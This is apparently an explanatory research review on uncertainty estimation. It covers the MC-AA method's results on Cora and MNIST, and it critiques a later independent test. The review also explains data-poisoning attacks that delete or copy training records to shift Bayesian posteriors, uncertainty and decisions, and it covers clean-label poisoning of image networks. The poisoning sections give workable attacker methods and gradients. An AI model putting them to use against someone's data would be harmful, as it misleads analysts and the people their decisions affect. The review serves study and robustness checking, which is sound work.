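Alarab and Prakoonwit trained six kinds of graph neural network: GCN, GraphConv, GAT, SAGEConv, LEConv and TAGConv. These differ in how they combine a publication's features with those of its neighbours. All six had two layers, with 16 units in the hidden layer. They were trained on 140 labelled publications, an average of 20 for each of Cora's seven subjects. Alarab and Prakoonwit used another 500 publications for validation and 1,000 for testing.

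MC-AA averaged the outputs for ten inputs perturbed by up to 0.15. Monte Carlo dropout used ten random passes, the deep ensemble used ten networks, and DUQ used one pass.

MC-AA compared well with the other methods on the ROC curve and on the share of all predictions that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. With GCN and TAGConv, it also had the highest share of certain predictions that were correct, which matters most to someone who acts on those predictions without checking them. DUQ marked the largest share of errors as uncertain with every network, but it did badly on the combined share of correct, certain predictions and wrong, uncertain ones. This happens when a method marks too many predictions as uncertain. If it marked all 1,000 publications as uncertain, it would catch every error but wouldn't help anyone decide which predictions to check.

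The ROC curve is the fairest of these comparisons because the other measures depend on a threshold on the rescaled uncertainties, and a threshold of 0.5 can be stricter for one method than for another. The discussion of the seven-class results gives no AUC figures, so "competitive" describes the curves rather than a measured margin.

The perturbed inputs are also unlike any real publication. In Cora, a word is either present (1) or absent (0), but MC-AA produces values such as 0.85, 0.15 and −0.15. Changing all 1,433 features by 0.15 equals, in total, inserting or deleting about 215 words. The training data contained no such inputs, so a network's output for them may be a poor measure of the uncertainty in its prediction for the original publication.

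MC-AA did poorly with LEConv. The likely causes discussed above, conflicting rival classes and the sign function, could affect any of the six networks. LEConv also has a peculiarity of its own. Its layer computes

xᵢ′ = Θ₁ xᵢ + Σⱼ (Θ₂ xᵢ − Θ₃ xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of publication i. The publication's own features appear once with Θ₁ and then once more with Θ₂ for every neighbour. If a publication has d neighbours, changing its features by δ changes the layer's output by (Θ₁ + dΘ₂)δ. A publication with many citation links may therefore react more strongly to the same perturbation, and get more mutual information, whether or not its predicted subject is correct. In the other five designs, the weight on a publication's own features doesn't grow with the number of neighbours.

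This conjecture can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of layer worked well when Alarab and Prakoonwit retrained LEConv to separate class 4 from the other six classes, which gave MC-AA its AUC of 0.889. MC-AA also marked fewer errors as certain than the other methods did.

The best-known Cora result for MC-AA, an AUC of 0.889, comes from a two-class task, so it does not show how well MC-AA handles seven classes. It also covers only one of the seven possible two-class versions, and the others might give better or worse results. If the retrained network got 100 of the 1,000 test publications wrong, a standard approximation gives the AUC a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.04, and the margin would be wider with fewer errors.

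### The digit images

For MNIST, Alarab and Prakoonwit used a convolutional network, which looks for small patterns across an image. They took its design from the original work on DUQ and trained the network for 30 passes through the data. It classified over 98 per cent of the test images correctly. The largest perturbation was 0.2, and every method except DUQ again averaged ten outputs.

MC-AA needed no conversion to two classes here. Its AUC of 0.98 was the highest of the four methods. The table gives the average rescaled uncertainty of wrong and correct predictions, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the difference between the two averages divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations.

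| Method | Wrong predictions | Correct predictions | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AA | 0.765 (0.144) | 0.099 (0.177) | 4.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.456 (0.220) | 0.016 (0.069) | 2.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.398 (0.218) | 0.012 (0.058) | 2.4 |
| DUQ | 0.272 (0.175) | 0.073 (0.085) | 1.4 |

The rescaling makes the averages hard to compare between methods. It doesn't affect the last column, because it changes the difference and the standard deviations by the same factor. MC-AA still does much better there, so its advantage on this measure isn't due to the scale.

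But MC-AA also gives correct predictions more uncertainty, on average six times as much as Monte Carlo dropout and eight times as much as the ensemble. Some of that difference could come from the rescaling, so it is safer to compare correct predictions with wrong ones within each method. The average correct prediction has 13 per cent as much uncertainty as the average wrong one with MC-AA, about 4 per cent with Monte Carlo dropout and 3 per cent with the ensemble.

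The formula for mutual information helps explain both results. Suppose the network is almost certain of one class on one side of a decision boundary and of another class on the other. If one of the ten perturbed images crosses the boundary, the mutual information is 0.33 nats. If two cross, it is 0.50, and if five cross, it reaches the two-class maximum of 0.69. Dividing by that maximum gives 0.47, 0.72 and 1, so an image gets a high score when only two of its ten versions cross. A misread digit close to the boundary will often get a high score, but so will a correctly read digit at the same distance on the other side.

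Cantelli's inequality uses only the averages and standard deviations in the table to limit how many images can fall on each side of a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, MC-AA flags at least 77 per cent of the errors and at most 16 per cent of the correct predictions, while Monte Carlo dropout flags at most 2 per cent of the correct predictions. With 9,800 correct predictions, these upper limits are about 1,600 and 200 images, though the actual numbers may be much lower. Monte Carlo dropout could miss many errors at 0.5, since its average uncertainty on wrong predictions is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more errors but produce more false alarms.

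### The 2 that the networks read as a 7

Alarab and Prakoonwit illustrate the problem with an MNIST image of a 2 that the networks for all four methods classified as a 7 with high confidence. They plot the four uncertainty estimates for this image next to the class probabilities.

The image illustrates why a user needs more than the predicted class, but it is a difficult case for mutual information. If the averaged prediction gives the 7 a probability of 0.9 and the 2 a probability of 0.1, its entropy is 0.33 nats, and mutual information can't exceed that. This limit falls as the averaged prediction becomes more confident in the wrong digit. The uncertainty for such an image can be high only relative to the other test images, and one image chosen by hand doesn't show how often that happens.

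### How much weight the MNIST result can bear

An accuracy above 98 per cent means the network made fewer than 200 errors on 10,000 test images. With 200 errors, the AUC of 0.98 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.014, and the margin grows as the number of errors falls. This margin accounts only for the choice of test images. Retraining the network would also change which images it gets wrong, and Alarab and Prakoonwit don't report results from repeated training.

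They tuned the perturbation size by experiment but name no validation set for MNIST. If they chose 0.2 by looking at the test images, the reported AUC is somewhat too high for new images. The competing methods also had tuned settings, so it isn't clear how much this favours MC-AA. Monte Carlo dropout may also have been at a disadvantage because it used only ten random passes. More passes would make its estimates less noisy, and Gal and Ghahramani used 100 in their demonstration with rotated digits.

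The task also suits MC-AA. Every test image was a digit of the same kind as the training images, so most errors probably came from ambiguous or badly written digits near a boundary. DUQ is mainly meant to detect inputs unlike the training data. This experiment included no such inputs, so DUQ's last place in the table is weak evidence about how well it detects them.

The paper gives the MNIST split as 90,000 training images and 10,000 test images, but the standard dataset has 60,000 training images. This is probably a typing error, though anyone repeating the experiment should check which split was used.

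The second slip, the wrong verbal definition of the false positive rate, could mislead a reader about the amount of checking required. Suppose a method flags 180 of 200 errors and 490 of 9,800 correct predictions. The formula, which is correct for a ROC curve, gives a false positive rate of 490/9,800, or 5 per cent. The verbal definition gives 490/670, or 73 per cent. Both numbers are useful, but only the second is the share of flagged images that a reviewer would check and find correctly classified. The AUC is unaffected if the researchers calculated it from their formula.

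### A later test by other researchers

Nobody appears to have repeated the Cora and MNIST experiments with the original settings. Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, ran the only known independent test of MC-AA. They used MC-AA as one of eleven baselines for their own method, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. Their comparison includes the entropy of a single ordinary prediction, which the earlier work lacked.

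The image tests measured whether each method ranked wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones. They used four image collections: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The score, called the relative area under the lift curve, is based on how accuracy changes as predictions are added from most to least certain. It is 1 for the best possible order and 0 for a random order. The results are averages over three runs.

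| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the ordinary prediction | 0.985 | 0.893 | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| Random noise added to the input | 0.985 | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.772 |
| Dropout inserted after training | 0.973 | 0.891 | 0.851 | 0.783 |
| MC-AA | 0.969 | 0.879 | 0.807 | 0.784 |

MC-AA did worse than plain entropy on all four datasets, and only on CIFAR-10 was the difference smaller than the variation between runs. This is the most direct evidence against MC-AA as a way to find errors, because entropy needs no perturbations.

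It isn't a fair test of the original method, however. Wang and Ji set the largest perturbation to 0.0001 for MNIST, which is at least 1,000 times smaller than the original after allowing for different pixel scales. They searched only between 0.0001 and 0.01, a range that excluded the original size. The value they chose was also the lowest in that range, which suggests that the search hadn't found the best size. MC-AA gets its large scores from images that cross a decision boundary, and almost none can do so with changes this small.

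Rounding errors may have made things worse. For small perturbations, mutual information falls with the square of the perturbation size. Suppose the largest perturbation changes the score difference between two classes by 0.01, and the network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9999. The mutual information is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹ nats. Single-precision arithmetic has rounding errors of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for probabilities close to 1, which is about 30 times larger. If Wang and Ji used single precision, rounding errors could have mostly determined the order of the most confident predictions. Larger perturbations or more precise arithmetic would have avoided this.

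The good results for random noise don't show that random directions are better than FGSM's. On MNIST, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.008 per pixel, 80 times the largest FGSM perturbation. That more than offsets FGSM's 28-fold advantage over random changes of the same size in a linear model with 784 inputs.

Wang and Ji also tested the methods on out-of-distribution images, which the original experiments had left out. Here the AUC is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets higher uncertainty than a familiar one. MC-AA did worse than entropy in seven of the eight pairings of image collections. For a network trained on house numbers and given CIFAR-10 photographs, MC-AA had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.90 for entropy. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and given photographs of scenes from another collection, LSUN, MC-AA had 0.32 and entropy 0.42. Both are below 0.5, so the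 unfamiliar photographs tended to get lower uncertainty than the familiar ones. The tiny perturbations may also have contributed to these results, but MC-AA should have this weakness at any moderate perturbation size.

The results for active learning were slightly better. Starting from small labelled sets, Wang and Ji added the most uncertain examples over ten rounds and averaged the accuracy on test data. Across the four collections, MC-AA averaged 46.7 per cent and entropy 46.0 per cent. MC-AA led on three of the four, but its lead was larger than the variation between runs only on CIFAR-100, where it scored 12.1 per cent against 11.6. On MNIST it led by 1.3 percentage points, but the entropy result had a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

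They also argue theoretically that perturbation methods can approximate a Bayesian network. As the training data grow without limit, the posterior narrows around the trained weights, and they approximate it by adding random noise of the same size to every weight. The two distributions can still differ in shape as they shrink towards the same point. For example, if the posterior variances of two weights after n training examples are 1/n and 4/n, the second weight's standard deviation is always twice the first's, which equal noise cannot reproduce. The argument then replaces noise in the weights with random noise in the input. MC-AA's perturbations all lie along one line, so the argument would not directly justify MC-AA even if the approximation of the posterior were fixed.

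MC-AA was also slower than entropy. With 100 perturbations per image, it took 33 seconds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while entropy took 3 seconds. The original version uses only ten perturbations, which would narrow the gap, but it still computes a gradient and runs each input several times. The extra computation would be justified only if MC-AA found errors that the entropy of the ordinary prediction misses. Running both on the same MNIST network, with perturbations of up to 0.2, would test this with little computation.

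## How can posterior samples tell an attacker which training records to delete or copy?

An attacker can draw samples from two posteriors, the genuine one given by the real training data and the target one the attacker wants, and compare how well each training record fits the two sets of samples. Deleting records that fit the genuine posterior better, and copying records that fit the target better, moves the model towards the target. Unlike MC-AA, this method changes the training data and relies on random sampling, so it is Monte Carlo poisoning in the strict sense. It can raise or lower a model's uncertainty, but nearly all the experiments so far have been on regression models, which predict a number instead of a class.

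### Weights, a budget and a target

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, consider an analyst who fits a Bayesian model with MCMC and doesn't suspect tampering. The attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, which gives the probability of each record given the model's parameters. The attacker can delete and copy records but can't invent or edit them. Such access is plausible when several organizations handle the data. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) notes that analysts often pool records from hospitals, registries, vendors and brokers.

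Each record i gets a whole-number weight wᵢ. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone and 2 adds one extra copy. If θ stands for the model's parameters and fᵢ(θ) for the logarithm of record i's likelihood, the analyst ends up with the posterior

p_w(θ) = p(θ) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(θ) ) / Z(w)

where p(θ) is the prior and Z(w) is the constant that makes the total probability equal one. A budget B limits the number of deletions and extra copies, so Σᵢ |wᵢ − 1| ≤ B. A second limit L caps the number of times any one record can appear.

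The attacker also chooses a target distribution q(θ), which might have the same centre as the genuine posterior but twice the spread. The attacker tries to make p_w as close as possible to q, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of ln q(θ) − ln p_w(θ) over draws from q, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same.

### Why samples are enough

The logarithm of p_w is Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(θ) + ln p(θ) − ln Z(w). Averaging over q and dropping everything that doesn't depend on the weights leaves

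−Σᵢ wᵢ E_q[fᵢ] + ln Z(w)

where E_q means the average over q. The derivative of the first part with respect to wᵢ is −E_q[fᵢ]. The second part looks harder, because Z(w) is an integral over all parameter values, ∫ p(θ) exp(Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(θ)) dθ, and nobody can compute it for most models. But differentiating the exponential multiplies the integrand by fᵢ(θ), and the derivative of a logarithm divides the result by Z(w). This gives the average of fᵢ over the current posterior, E_w[fᵢ]. The gradient is therefore

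∂KL/∂wᵢ = E_w[fᵢ] − E_q[fᵢ]

Both terms are averages, so the attacker can estimate them without Z(w) by drawing parameter values from each distribution and averaging the record's log-likelihood over the draws. If the difference is positive, the record fits the current posterior better than the target, and lowering its weight reduces the divergence. If it is negative, adding a copy helps. The attacker must be able to sample from the target but doesn't need a formula for its density. Carreau and colleagues chose this direction of the divergence because the reverse would also require the density.

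The second derivatives of the objective are the covariances of the log-likelihoods under the current posterior, so the objective is convex (bowl-shaped). A search over fractional weights therefore can't get stuck in a poor local solution, though a search restricted to whole numbers might.

### Ten records

Take a regression line through the origin, y = θx plus noise with a known standard deviation of 1, and a flat prior on the slope θ. Eight records have x = 1 or −1, one has x = 3 and one has x = −3. The slope's posterior standard deviation is 1/√(Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ²), which gives the following results:

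| Training data | Sum of squares | Standard deviation of the slope | Relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten records | 26 | 0.196 | 1 |
| Two far records deleted | 8 | 0.354 | 1.80 |
| Two far records duplicated | 44 | 0.151 | 0.77 |

Deleting or duplicating the two far records need not change the slope estimate. If both lie the same distance above the fitted line, or the same distance below it, their effects on the slope cancel out and the estimate stays exactly the same. The analyst would make the same predictions as before, but would trust them less than the genuine data justify after a deletion, or more after a duplication.

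The gradient picks out these two records. If a distribution of slopes has mean m and variance v, the average log-likelihood of record i is, apart from a constant,

−½ [ (yᵢ − m xᵢ)² + v xᵢ² ]

When the target has the same mean as the current posterior but a different variance v_q, the first term cancels and the gradient is ½ xᵢ² (v_q − v). For a target with twice the standard deviation, this is 0.52 for each far record and 0.06 for each of the others. Deleting any of the ten would help the attacker, but the far records would help most. For a narrower target, the sign reverses and the attacker would copy the far records first. The gradient doesn't depend on y, so a record can be useful to the attacker without being an outlier in the usual sense.

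The example also shows that raising uncertainty is easier than lowering it. Deletions can reduce the sum of squares almost to zero, which makes the standard deviation as large as the attacker likes. If each record can appear at most twice, copying can only double the sum, which cuts the standard deviation by at most 29 per cent.

### Searching for whole-number weights

Carreau and colleagues use two kinds of search. One, *rounded relaxation*, allows fractional weights at first. Starting with every weight at 1, the attacker estimates the gradient from samples, moves each weight a little against it, and shifts the result to the nearest point within the budget. The new weights define a new posterior, so the attacker has to sample again before the next step. When the improvement becomes negligible, the attacker rounds the weights to whole numbers, so 0.3 becomes 0, 1.6 becomes 2, and 0.8 goes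 back to 1. If the budget is too small for all these changes, the attacker prioritizes the weights closest to their new whole numbers.

*Integer-steps coordinate descent* keeps the record weights as integers. At each step, the attacker deletes or copies the record with the largest predicted improvement, then samples from the posterior again.

They compared both searches with a one-shot attack adapted from FGSM. It estimates the gradient only once and changes the B records with the largest values, so it can overshoot the target. In the ten-record example, suppose the target posterior is 1.8 times as wide as the original. Deleting the two far records reaches the target, and the gradient for the other eight falls to zero. A one-shot attack with a budget of four would still delete two more records, because their gradients were positive at the start, and would make the posterior 2.1 times as wide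 as the original.

The one-shot attack is faster, however. On housing data with 404 records and a budget of 60 changes, it took 5 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for rounded relaxation and 156 seconds for the stepwise search. Repeated sampling accounts for nearly all of the extra time. In a simulation with 100 records, rounded relaxation's results got worse when the budget rose above 40 changes, because rounding altered more of the weights.

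### How far the uncertainty moved

In most of the 2025 experiments the attacker tried to move an estimate, but in one, reported in the paper's supplement, the attacker tried to change the uncertainty. That experiment used 100 simulated records with one normally distributed predictor, and the posterior standard deviation of the slope was 0.048. The attacker's target posteriors had the same centre as the genuine one, but their spread for the slope was either ten times as large or one tenth as large.

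The attacks fell well short of both targets but had a clear effect. The standard deviation doubled with 25 changes and nearly tripled with 40. When the aim was to lower it, it fell by only about 25 per cent, even with 35 or more changes. The searches mostly deleted or copied records with large values of x, as the ten-record example would suggest. The formula from that example also predicts the size of the effects quite well, if the attacker deletes or duplicates the records furthest from the centre of a normal distribution:

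| Aim | Changes to 100 records | Reported standard deviation, relative to the original | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 25 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Raise | 40 | Nearly 3 | 2.8 |
| Lower | 35 | About 0.75 | 0.74 |

The supplement also reports that the square root of the slope's variance parameter halved. That can't be right for the one-shot attack, which adds at most one copy of each record and so can't lower the square root by more than 29 per cent. The variance parameter itself probably halved.

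These are large budgets. Under the same formula, deleting only one of the 100 records would raise the standard deviation by about 4 or 5 per cent. For well-behaved data, an attack on uncertainty alone seems to require changing a substantial share of the training set.

Data with extreme values are more vulnerable. Carreau and colleagues attacked data from a trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses, aiming to make the loans look strongly beneficial. The genuine data gave an average effect on profit of −4.71, with a standard deviation of 6.02. Twenty changes, equal to 0.12 per cent of the data, raised the estimate to 6.28 and lowered the standard deviation to 3.22. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that holds the effect with 95 per cent posterior probability, became 0.02 to 12.43, which just excludes zero.

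The standard deviation fell by 47 per cent here, far more than copying could achieve in the simulation. The predictor in this trial only records whether a business was offered a loan, so 20 changes out of 16,560 hardly affect its sum of squares. The fall must have come from the estimated noise. A few businesses with extreme profits had inflated it, and deleting such records greatly reduced it. If the data contain extreme outcomes, an attacker can therefore make an estimate look much more certain than it should by deleting a few records.

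The attacker doesn't always need to know the analyst's prior. On the housing data, 30 changes moved the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to about 0.7, and attacks computed with the wrong prior worked about as well. A strong prior centred near the genuine value gave some protection, and with the strongest one tested, the estimate stayed between 1.4 and 1.6.

### Choosing a few quantities instead of a whole posterior

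Having to specify a complete target can work against the attacker. In the loan trial, one business's outcome was so extreme that deleting that business alone would have shifted the estimated effect noticeably in the attacker's favour. But when the target was mild and only one deletion was allowed, the search kept the business, because deleting it would also have changed the noise estimate, which had to stay the same under the target.

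Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, remove this requirement. The attacker picks a few functions of the parameters, h₁(θ), h₂(θ) and so on, and a desired posterior average tⱼ for each. The objective is the sum of squared misses:

F(w) = Σⱼ ( E_w[hⱼ] − tⱼ )²

Everything else about the posterior can change freely. The gradient again needs only samples, because the derivative of E_w[hⱼ] with respect to wᵢ is the covariance between hⱼ and fᵢ under the current posterior:

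∂F/∂wᵢ = 2 Σⱼ ( E_w[hⱼ] − tⱼ ) · Cov_w(hⱼ, fᵢ)

Giving a record more weight raises the average of hⱼ if the record is most probable under the same draws of θ that make hⱼ large. The attacker no longer has to sample from a target distribution. However, the objective is generally not convex, so the search may end at weights that aren't the best available.

An attack on the uncertainty of a coefficient β sets targets for the posterior averages of two functions. The first is β itself, with its genuine average β̄ as the target, so that the estimate stays in place. The second measures the spread and should be (β − β̄)², because a small shift in the mean hardly affects it. The average of β² is the variance plus the square of the mean, so an attack that uses β² instead can raise that average by moving the mean, without widening the posterior. This happened in the 2026 experiment, where the mean was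 about 2, the variance was 0.014 and the attacker wanted a variance of 0.5. The average of β² had to rise from about 4.01 to 4.5. Moving the mean from 2 to 2.11 produces most of that rise and lowers the objective by 94 per cent. The search moved the mean in this way and then stalled, with the variance at or below its original value for every budget.

With this second choice, the attack worked on 200 simulated records with two correlated predictors. After 100 changes, the iterative searches had raised the variance from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28, which increased the standard deviation by a factor of 4 to 4.5, from about 0.12 to about 0.5. The estimate also moved, but it stayed within about 0.15 of its genuine value. This is slightly more than one original standard deviation but far less than the width of the new posterior. The one-shot attack widened the posterior much less and displaced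 the estimate.

The same search that reached a variance of 0.28 reached only 0.15 when it tried to match a complete target posterior. The full target also required a much weaker correlation between the two coefficients, and reweighting the records could not weaken the correlation that much while also increasing the variance.

Naveiro and colleagues chose a limit of 100 changes, half of the dataset, for illustration. At 80 changes, or 40 per cent of the records, the variance grew about ninefold, so the standard deviation tripled. The 2025 attack had about the same effect with the same share of the data. Moment matching thus makes the target easier to specify but doesn't seem to make each change much more effective. Naveiro and colleagues didn't test an attack that lowers the variance, so the direct evidence on that still comes from the 2025 simulation.

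Naveiro and colleagues describe related work by Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday (2026) in which the attacker alters the values inside the records instead of deleting or copying them. This gives the attacker more freedom, but the analysis covers only models whose prior and posterior belong to the same family of distributions.

### Seven homes and a decision

An attacker often cares less about the posterior than about the decision someone bases on it. Naveiro and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across 85 counties in Minnesota. A regulator must decide whether to order work on a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, and the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188 under the model, so the regulator should order the work. The attacker is a developer who wants to avoid the work and can delete survey records from any county except Lake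 County.

The difference between the two expected costs is a posterior average, so the attacker can use it as the only function to match. Deleting seven homes, 0.76 per cent of the data, from five counties other than Lake County lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. With six deletions, the two costs were equal. The deletions affect Lake County because the model shares information between counties, which normally improves its estimates where data are scarce.

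Part of this effect came from the change in the prediction's uncertainty. The model predicts the logarithm of the radon level, and very high levels are rare but costly, so the expected cost rises with both the mean and the variance of the prediction. The lower predicted level for the county accounted for roughly 173 of the reduction, and the smaller predictive variance for roughly 46, about a fifth of the total. The researchers chose Lake County because its expected cost was already close to the threshold. Seven deletions would not reverse the decision in every county, but a developer would also have the most reason to attack borderline cases.

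### The same calculation as a robustness check

Statisticians had worked on nearly the same problem without an attacker. If dropping a handful of records would reverse a study's conclusion, the conclusion may not hold beyond that dataset. In *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024) look for such records using the same weighted posterior, with weights of 0 or 1.

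There are more than 10⁵⁴ ways to drop 0.1 per cent of the 16,560 businesses in the loan trial. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that testing them all, at one minute of MCMC each, would take about 10⁴⁸ years. They instead use the draws the analyst already has to compute the covariance between the quantity of interest and each record's log-likelihood, then add up the largest effects. They also estimate how much random sampling could have changed the answer, because the covariances come from a limited number of draws. The method was accurate for linear regression but gave mixed results for hierarchical models, which share information between groups as the radon model does.

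This ranking is essentially a one-shot poisoning attack. Naveiro and colleagues show that their one-shot method ranks records the same way as the robustness check when the attacker can only delete records and targets a single average. Anyone who can run the check can therefore produce a list of records to delete. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026), which describes a deletion check that works with millions of records, acknowledges this risk but argues for openness, since the sensitivity exists whether or not anyone measures it.

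An analyst who relies on a one-shot check, which ranks the records only once, can also wrongly conclude that a result is safe. Naveiro and colleagues attacked data from a survey of zinc in the soil at 152 sites along the river Meuse, where the genuine data showed more zinc at sites that often flood. Rounded relaxation brought the estimated effect of flooding close to zero by deleting 20 sites, with a credible interval from −0.21 to 0.30. The one-shot attack failed to do this even with 40 deletions, because its ranking went out of date as the posterior changed.

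A bad score on such a check doesn't mean that somebody has tampered with the data. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) points out that existing methods calculate how much a result changes when records are removed, but give little guidance on how much change should cause concern. One of its examples is the finding that rugged terrain is associated with better economic outcomes in Africa, which may depend on two small island nations. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* extends the idea from deletions to additions by examining how far a result could move if each source of data contributed a limited number of extra records.

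### What changes with a classifier

The closest evidence on classification is a test on text messages in the 2025 supplement. Carreau and colleagues trained a Bayesian logistic regression, a linear two-class model, on 979 messages to separate spam from ordinary messages by the presence or absence of 48 words. It classified 86 per cent of the test messages correctly. The word "your" was a sign of spam, with only a 0.6 per cent posterior probability that its coefficient was negative, and the attacker wanted to reverse this association.

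The one-shot attack raised that probability above 90 per cent with 25 changes. It needed 10 changes for the word "send", whose coefficient was less certain to begin with. The more elaborate searches didn't reach 90 per cent for either word, because they were also designed to limit changes to the other coefficients. In the runs for which the supplement gives a breakdown, most of the changes were deletions of spam messages containing the target word.

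This shows that the method works on a classifier's parameters, but it provides little evidence about predictive uncertainty because the target left the posterior's spread unchanged. The supplement gives the accuracy only for untampered data, so it is unclear whether anyone monitoring accuracy would have noticed the attack.

An attack on a classifier's uncertainty would probably differ from the regression case, because a record's effect on the precision also depends on its predicted probability. In a logistic model with one feature x, a training record adds about p(1 − p)x² to the precision of the coefficient, where p is the predicted probability of either class. A record with p = 0.5 therefore adds about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99 and the same x. To raise the uncertainty, an attacker would delete records that lie near the decision boundary and have large feature values. For small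 spreads, mutual information is proportional to the variance of the score difference across posterior draws. If the standard deviation of the coefficient were 1.8 times as large, as in the ten-record example, the mutual information would more than triple, even if the predicted classes stayed the same.

One further difficulty with deep networks is that their parameters are hard to interpret. A housing analyst cares about the effect of an extra room, but a single weight in a deep network has no such meaning, and many different settings of the weights can give the same predictions. Carreau and colleagues say their method could attack deep Bayesian models, but they chose not to test any because models without interpretable parameters are less attractive targets for this kind of manipulation.

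Moment matching could, in principle, avoid that difficulty because the functions hⱼ can depend on the network's predictions instead of on single weights. As in the earlier three-class example, an attacker could lower the mutual information for an input without changing the prediction by holding the average class probabilities fixed and raising the average entropy. For the ten MNIST digits, this would take eleven averages per input. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 experiments include such an attack. A gradient also only ranks the training records and doesn't guarantee that deleting or copying them can reach the target.

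Computation is the other difficulty. The attack on the radon survey used up to 14,400 posterior draws (24 steps of 600), and the limit for the simulated regressions was a million. In a deep ensemble, each draw would be a separately trained network. Monte Carlo dropout needs much less computation per draw, but the attacker would still have to retrain the network after each change to the training records' weights. The covariance formula also assumes draws from the true posterior, which dropout only approximates. Carreau and colleagues suggest variational inference as a way to reach larger models, but its draws would also be approximate. Most attacks that have poisoned the uncertainty estimates of deep image networks have avoided posterior sampling.

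## Can poisoned training images make a deep network confident about what it should reject?

Poisoned training images can make a deep network confident about inputs it should reject, at least when the attacker picks those inputs in advance. In *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) altered training data so that a network became confident about one chosen out-of-distribution input while maintaining its overall performance. The altered records kept their correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. Other researchers have made networks accept unfamiliar images with a trigger, a small pattern that the attacker plants in the training data and later adds to the inputs. The most detailed measurements of how often poisoning succeeds come from attacks that try to change the predicted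 class, which is not quite the same as creating false confidence.

### Why the attacker's problem has two levels

The attacker chooses the poisoned records P from a set Φ of permitted changes. The victim then trains a network on P together with the clean data D, and the attacker's success depends on the trained weights ŵ:

choose P in Φ to minimise A(ŵ), where ŵ is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

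Here L is the training loss and A is the attacker's objective. An attacker who wants a particular misclassification would set A to the loss on the target input with the wrong label. An attacker who wants false confidence about an outlier x* could set A to the entropy of the class probabilities for x*. The attacks on Bayesian regression have the same structure, except that Φ allows only deletions and copies and a posterior replaces the single ŵ.

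The poisoned records affect A only through the trained weights. To improve a poisoned image x_c, the attacker therefore has to work out how the weights would move if its pixels changed:

∇A = (∂ŵ/∂x_c)ᵀ ∇_w A

The first factor is the hard one. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the loss gradient is zero, and it has to stay zero when x_c changes. Differentiating this condition gives

∇A = −(∇ₓ∇_w L) H⁻¹ ∇_w A

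where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For p weights, H has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. A small digit classifier with 450,000 weights would need about 800 gigabytes just to store H in single precision. Iterative methods avoid storing it, but the formula still assumes that training has reached an accurate minimum, and people usually stop training a deep network well before that.

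*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) replaces the exact minimum with a fixed number of ordinary training steps, T, and differentiates through those steps. This normally requires storing the weights from every step. To save memory, the method keeps only the final weights and recovers the earlier ones by running training backwards, adding back the multiple of the gradient that each step subtracted. The computation grows in proportion to T.

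A model with a single weight shows why a short training run can be enough. Suppose training moves the weight from 0 towards the average of ten numbers, covering a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. Raising one of the numbers by 1 raises the weight by 0.1 at the exact minimum, and by 0.088 after 20 steps. The attacker therefore gets the right direction and nearly the right size for the effect of the change without waiting for training to finish, though this isn't guaranteed for a deep network.

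The 2017 work was also the first to treat poisoning with more than two classes. With many classes, an attacker can try to cause errors of any kind or one specific error. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried both on a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Adding less than 6 per cent poisoned images almost doubled the overall error rate. In an attack meant to make the classifier mistake 8s for 3s, adding less than 4 per cent poisoned images raised the error rate on 8s from about 20 to 50 per cent.

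When the researchers used the same method to add ten poisoned images to 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, the error rate of a deep convolutional network rose only slightly, while that of the simpler classifier rose from 2 to 4.3 per cent. All these attacks gave the poisoned images wrong labels and were designed to cause errors, so they provide little evidence about uncertainty.

Later attacks on deep networks mostly avoid differentiating through training. In gradient matching, the attacker alters training images so that their gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient that would train the network to misclassify the target. In feature collision, the attacker alters a training image so that its features resemble the target's. Both attacks can keep the labels correct and use changes too small for a person to see.

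### A false region of confidence

Zeng and colleagues used correctly labelled poisoned training images to attack a network's uncertainty estimates. The images make the network highly confident in a region around an input that it would otherwise have rejected. The attacker doesn't need to change the input itself, unlike in the prediction-time attacks in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022).

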